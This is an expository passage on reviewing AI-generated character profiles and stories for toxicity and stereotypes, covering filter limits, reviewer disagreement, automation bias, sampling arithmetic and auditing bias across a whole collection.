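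Safety models can miss biased text as well. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), GPT-4o-mini played a user in conversations with other models, and Google's safety model ShieldGemma checked the dialogues. Some biased replies still got through, even though the researchers counted everything after a blocked turn as blocked. An LLM judge can at least be asked a more suitable question, such as whether a profile explains a character's abilities by ethnicity or gender.

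## Manual review, and what the two checks catch together

Reviewers can recognise some things that a filter misclassifies, such as a villain's threat or a reclaimed slur used among friends. But they disagree with one another and tend to accept what a machine has already suggested, so how well manual review works depends on who reads the texts and how the team presents them.

### Disagreement between reviewers

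Reviewers' beliefs can predict their judgements better than their race can. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 short posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing ("I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"), five were in African American English, and five merely contained swear words.

The higher participants scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the prejudiced posts (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist (−0.44), while people who thought that hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Race made a comparatively small difference. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants at 3.59. A team that recruits reviewers of several races but similar politics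 will therefore miss much of the variation in ratings.

Perspective's scores for the prejudiced posts were closer to the ratings of people with strong racist beliefs than to those of other participants. A filter and a reviewer can therefore miss the same kind of content, in which case the second check adds little.

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took posts about eight groups from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders judged how toxic each post would be to that group. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders were usually stricter, especially about posts on women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, but they more often missed harm in posts about Asians.

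Identity probably explains only part of that 27.5%. Agreement between individual raters ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so two panels from the same group would also have disagreed fairly often. When the researchers added invented comments before and after each post as context, disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other groups. Reviewers may therefore disagree more about a whole story than about a single line.

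*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about how different people understand a text. A majority vote discards that information, so a profile that one of three reviewers objects to passes as if nobody had objected. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends that people from the targeted communities review content about them. A team with few reviewers could at least keep the individual votes and look again at every split decision.

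### The pull of a suggested label

Reviewers who see a machine's verdict first often adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, a majority of an excerpt's five readers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could see those labels. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions saved no time, although people felt more confident.

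The influence also inflated the model's measured performance. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels people chose alone and 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions. These labels were for themes rather than toxicity, but reasonable people disagree about both. A team will probably overestimate its filter's accuracy if it measures the filter against decisions reviewers made after seeing the filter's verdict.

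In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables, with errors planted among them. Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules. Reviewers may likewise catch slurs more often than stereotypes, since they can spot a slur at a glance but have to think about why a compliment is insulting. People who liked AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy did not help. Participants also rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one, so requiring a written reason for every rejection may discourage reviewers from rejecting text.

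Ignoring an AI's advice is not enough to prevent errors. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding it at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected, so the participants seem to have been only slightly better than chance at recognising bad advice.

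Suggestions can also reduce bias. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and merchants. Suggestions labelled as coming from AI weakened most of their biases towards the more powerful side, but strengthened or introduced a few. The researchers had carefully prepared these suggestions from real moderators' judgements, so a filter's raw output might help less.

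The way a system explains its verdict also affects people's judgments. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) found that people followed a model's wrong predictions less often when they also saw an argument against them, with no significant loss of accuracy. *BiasX* (2023) gave moderators a short explanation of the stereotype that a post implied. Moderators recognised about 64% of the harmful posts in a difficult set when experts wrote the explanations, and 56% when a model wrote them, although 40% of the model's explanations were wrong on this set. The explanations added four or five seconds per post.

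### Fatigue and distress

Professional moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about 42 words in ten seconds, less than half of a 100-word profile.

Moderators also report anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. Much of that evidence concerns violent images and videos. Generated profiles are usually milder, but an effective filter sends the worst of them to reviewers. People from the targeted group may be the best judges of these texts, yet *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* warns that repeatedly reading slurs and threats against one's own community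 is a psychological burden.

*HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that alters hateful text to protect the moderators who read it. The tool could work for obvious abuse, but it suits fiction less well because a reviewer may need the exact words to decide whether a scene portrays the speaker as wrong.

### What the 3.2% in *PersonaHate* measures

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) created personas to generate training data for hate speech detectors. They selected long, hostile posts from /pol/, a politically extreme section of the forum 4chan, and had GPT-4o describe the likely writer of each. After they removed near-duplicates, 257,473 personas remained.

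Three people then compared each of 400 personas with the original post. They rated the personas 4.2 out of 5 for fidelity on average, and flagged 3.2% as containing "stereotypical characterization". The researchers conclude that there was little stereotyping.

The paper does not define that phrase, and reviewers could have understood it in several ways. For example, a hypothetical persona might be "an angry, unemployed man who thinks immigrants are criminals". If the post supports every detail, a reviewer checking whether GPT-4o had added clichés would pass the persona. A reviewer looking for stock characters might flag it as the typical internet extremist. Another might flag the stereotype about immigrants, even though the persona only attributes it to the man.

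The first interpretation seems most likely, because the reviewers could see the post and the researchers wanted to know whether the extraction had introduced stereotypes. In that case, the 3.2% measures what GPT-4o added, not the prejudice the personas were meant to have. When GPT-4o-mini wrote monologues for a selection of the 4chan personas, 21.3% were hate speech, compared with 6.8% for general-purpose personas.

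The paper also gives no figure for how often the reviewers agreed about stereotypes. All three agreed on 281 of 400 texts when judging whether a text was hate speech, which was a simpler question and one for which they had a definition. They probably agreed no more often about stereotypes, because that question relied on an undefined phrase.

Even taken at face value, 3.2% of the full pool would be about 8,200 personas. Comparing each persona only with its own post also misses repetition across personas. In at least three of the paper's six printed examples, GPT-4o describes the writer as frustrated. That description is accurate for each post, but it could become a caricature if repeated across a quarter of a million personas.

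### Language models as substitute reviewers

Recruiting varied reviewers is expensive, so some researchers have a language model judge each text several times under different personas. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher tried this with 1,000 personas and two small models in *Personas with Attitudes* (2024). The personas made the judgements more varied, and each persona had much the same effect every time. But larger panels, up to 100 personas, did not come closer to the majority opinion of human raters.

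Adding "black" or "conservative" to a neutral persona changed its ratings little. On a five-point scale, Qwen's Black personas gave anti-Black posts an average toxicity rating of 4.69, and its conservative personas gave them 4.61. Mistral's averages were 4.51 and 4.58, the opposite order from what studies of people would predict. The differences were much larger for a few posts. Qwen's Black personas rated one friendly use of a reclaimed slur 2.3 points lower than its conservative personas did, so its ratings reflected at least one well-known dispute.

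*Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) compares the judgments of models given a persona with those of real raters of the same race and gender. A persona usually brought a model's answers closer to the group's, but "Hispanic woman" was the exception. Real Hispanic women called 65% of the posts they rated offensive, the highest share of any group, yet models given this persona called posts offensive less often than with no persona.

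The best results came from a small classifier that combined each model's answers to four prompts. The classifier had to be trained on labels from real people in each group, so this approach reduces the need for varied reviewers but doesn't remove it. Persona judges may also caricature the people they replace, as generated profiles do. It is safer to use the personas to find texts they label differently, and send those to human reviewers.

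### A worked example with 10,000 profiles

In a hypothetical example, a developer generates 10,000 character profiles, of which 200 are overtly toxic, 1,000 contain a subtle stereotype and 8,800 are clean. The filter catches 90% of the toxic profiles and 10% of the stereotyped ones, and wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones. Measured rates vary widely, but it is realistic for a filter to detect abuse much better than polite stereotypes.

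| | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Stereotyped | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Clean | 8,800 | 264 | 8,536 |
| All | 10,000 | 544 | 9,456 |

Almost half of the flagged profiles (264 of 544) are clean, so deleting every flagged profile would discard many good characters. The 9,456 profiles that pass the filter include only 20 toxic ones but 900 stereotyped ones.

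Now the developer reads a random 300 of the profiles that passed. The chance that the sample contains no toxic profile is about

(1 − 20 ÷ 9,456)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

A careful reader would therefore have a better than even chance of finding nothing toxic, although the collection still contains 20 toxic profiles. The same sample would contain about 29 stereotyped profiles (300 × 900 ÷ 9,456). A reader who recognised half of them would have ample evidence of a problem, but removing those 14 or 15 would leave about 885 stereotyped profiles in the collection. Reviewing a random sample is a good way to estimate how common a fault is, but it removes few of the faulty profiles.

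### The rule of three

A sample in which nobody finds anything still puts a limit on how common the fault can be. If a share p of the profiles is toxic, the chance that n random profiles are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

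By the rule of three, with 300 clean profiles the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 95 of the 9,456 profiles. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 clean profiles.

The rule assumes that the reader recognises every bad profile. If the reader catches only a share r of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × r). For example, a reader who notices half of all subtle stereotypes could find none in 300 profiles, and the rate could still be as high as 2%.

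Serious faults are often rarer than 1%. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets and found that an average of 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 300 tweets has about a 42% chance of containing no hateful ones.

### Choosing which profiles to read

If the developer has reason to suspect that the model stereotypes certain groups, a sample weighted toward those groups finds more faults than a random one. Suppose that 2,000 of the passed profiles describe members of those groups and that 600 of them (30%) contain a stereotype. Of the other 7,456, 300 (4%) contain one. A reader who takes 200 profiles from the first part and 100 from the second will see about 64 stereotyped profiles, compared with about 29 in a random sample of 300.

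The raw rate in this sample, 64 of 300 or 21%, would greatly overstate the problem. The developer has to give each part its true weight:

(2,000 × 0.30 + 7,456 × 0.04) ÷ 9,456 ≈ 0.095

This table compares the options, assuming 24 seconds of reading per profile and an even spread of the toxic profiles that the filter missed:

| What people read | Profiles | Time | Toxic among them | Stereotyped among them |
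|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged profiles only | 544 | 3.6 hours | 180 | 100 |
| Random sample of the rest | 300 | 2 hours | 0.6 | 29 |
| Weighted sample of the rest | 300 | 2 hours | 0.6 | 64 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 67 hours | 200 | 1,000 |

Reading only flagged profiles is the quickest way to find abuse, but it does not show what the filter missed. The weighted sample depends on knowing which groups are at risk. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Chinese models, some of the most toxic remarks were about younger sisters and middle-school students, whom few developers would have listed. Including some profiles from outside the suspected groups gives reviewers at least a chance of finding such cases.

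### The case for using both checks

When people read only the flagged profiles, a bad profile disappears only if the filter flags it and a person confirms the decision. The combined recall is therefore the product of the two. Assume that the reviewers recognise every toxic profile and half of the stereotyped ones, roughly in line with the results in *BiasX*:

toxic: 0.90 × 1.00 = 90%

stereotyped: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

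Manual review of this kind can't raise recall above the filter's own. Its main benefit is to restore harmless texts. In the example, the reviewers restore the 264 clean profiles, along with 50 stereotyped ones that they fail to recognise. The final collection has 9,770 profiles, of which 20 are toxic and 950 stereotyped. The share of toxic profiles has fallen from 2% to 0.2%, but the share of stereotyped ones only from 10% to 9.7%.

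Manual review is well worth the time for overt abuse, since 3.6 hours of reading removes nine tenths of it without removing good characters. Reviewers can also correct some errors of context, such as by keeping a cruel commander whose profile makes clear that he is the villain.

Evidence from real platforms supports the same division of labour. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that about half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets with the highest classifier scores. Moderators who read only those tweets would find hateful ones about 16 times as often as in a random sample. According to *HateBuffer*, X reported in 2024 that it had automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech, leaving nearly all the rest to people.

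The two checks would be more informative together if the developer mixed the 544 flagged profiles with 300 random ones from the rest and hid the filter's results from the reviewers. They could not then simply copy those results, and their decisions on the 300 would show roughly how much the filter had missed. The whole task would take less than six hours.

### Why aggregate bias escapes both checks

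A bias that shows only across many stories can get past both a filter and a human reader, even if neither makes a mistake on any single story. In a set of 2,000 detective stories, each with five suspects and one culprit, characters from immigrant families might make up 2,000 of the 10,000 suspects but 900 of the 2,000 culprits. A suspect from an immigrant family would then be guilty 45% of the time, compared with about 14% (1,100 of 8,000) for other suspects.

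Each of these stories is acceptable, since immigrants in fiction can commit murders like anyone else. Nothing in the 900th story with an immigrant culprit makes it worse than the first, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject it.

Even a careful check with a well-chosen threshold can't catch a skew across stories if it is applied to each story separately. If its rule accepts stories with immigrant culprits and stories with local ones, it accepts any mixture of the two, whether immigrants are guilty in 400 stories or in 900. The only stricter rule would ban immigrant culprits altogether, which would make every immigrant in the stories innocent.

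Someone who reads many stories in a row may still notice a pattern, especially an obvious one like Gemini's 64 old men called Arthur. But teams usually divide the reading among several people. In a sample of 50 detective stories, about 22 would have an immigrant culprit, which would look strange only to a reader who also counted the immigrants among the suspects.

### Auditing the whole set

The remedy is to check the collection as a whole. For the detective stories, a language model could list every suspect's background and name the culprit, and a short program could then count the combinations of background and guilt. This is inexpensive, but someone should check a sample of the model's answers by hand, as *StereoTales* did.

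Counting reveals a pattern but not its cause, which the developer can look for by swapping identities. Suppose one prompt includes an immigrant gardener with debts and a local doctor. The developer swaps their backgrounds, keeps everything else the same, and generates the story again several times. If the guilty character is now usually the immigrant doctor, the model is reacting to the background. If it is still usually the gardener, the problem lies in prompts that keep giving immigrants the jobs and debts of a likely suspect. A swap test needs at least twice as many stories, and it only covers identities that someone thought to swap.

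The developer can then correct the set by regenerating 500 of the stories with a different culprit. This would leave 400 of the 2,000 immigrants guilty (20%) and 1,600 of the 8,000 other characters guilty (also 20%), but the new stories would have to go through the filter and the readers again. Deleting stories avoids this, but bringing immigrants down to 20% of the culprits would waste 625 of the 900 stories with immigrant culprits, leaving 275 in a set of 1,375.

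*PersonaHate* shows how much text rebalancing can discard. The researchers kept up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts for each of 34 groups, which reduced the set from 791,283 generated texts to 67,452, or 8.5% of the original. The largest group in the balanced set is only about 1.17 times the size of the smallest. But the procedure balanced only the groups and the labels, so hateful texts about one group could still be much cruder than those about another.

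Balancing several traits at once is harder. Two genders, five backgrounds, four age ranges and ten roles make 400 combinations, so 2,000 culprits would average five per combination. Some combinations will look biased by chance, and correcting one can disturb another. Equal counts also don't measure how the stories portray people. Immigrants and locals might be guilty equally often, but the immigrants might always kill for money and the locals for love.

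The hardest decision is how often characters from each group should be guilty. Equal rates seem fair for detective stories, but a developer who wants realism might follow crime statistics. Those statistics partly reflect which crimes people report and whom the police arrest, and the murders in detective fiction hardly resemble real ones. Another developer might make immigrants guilty less often to counteract stereotypes that readers already know. As with profiles, the right target depends on the purpose, and the developer should choose it before seeing the counts.
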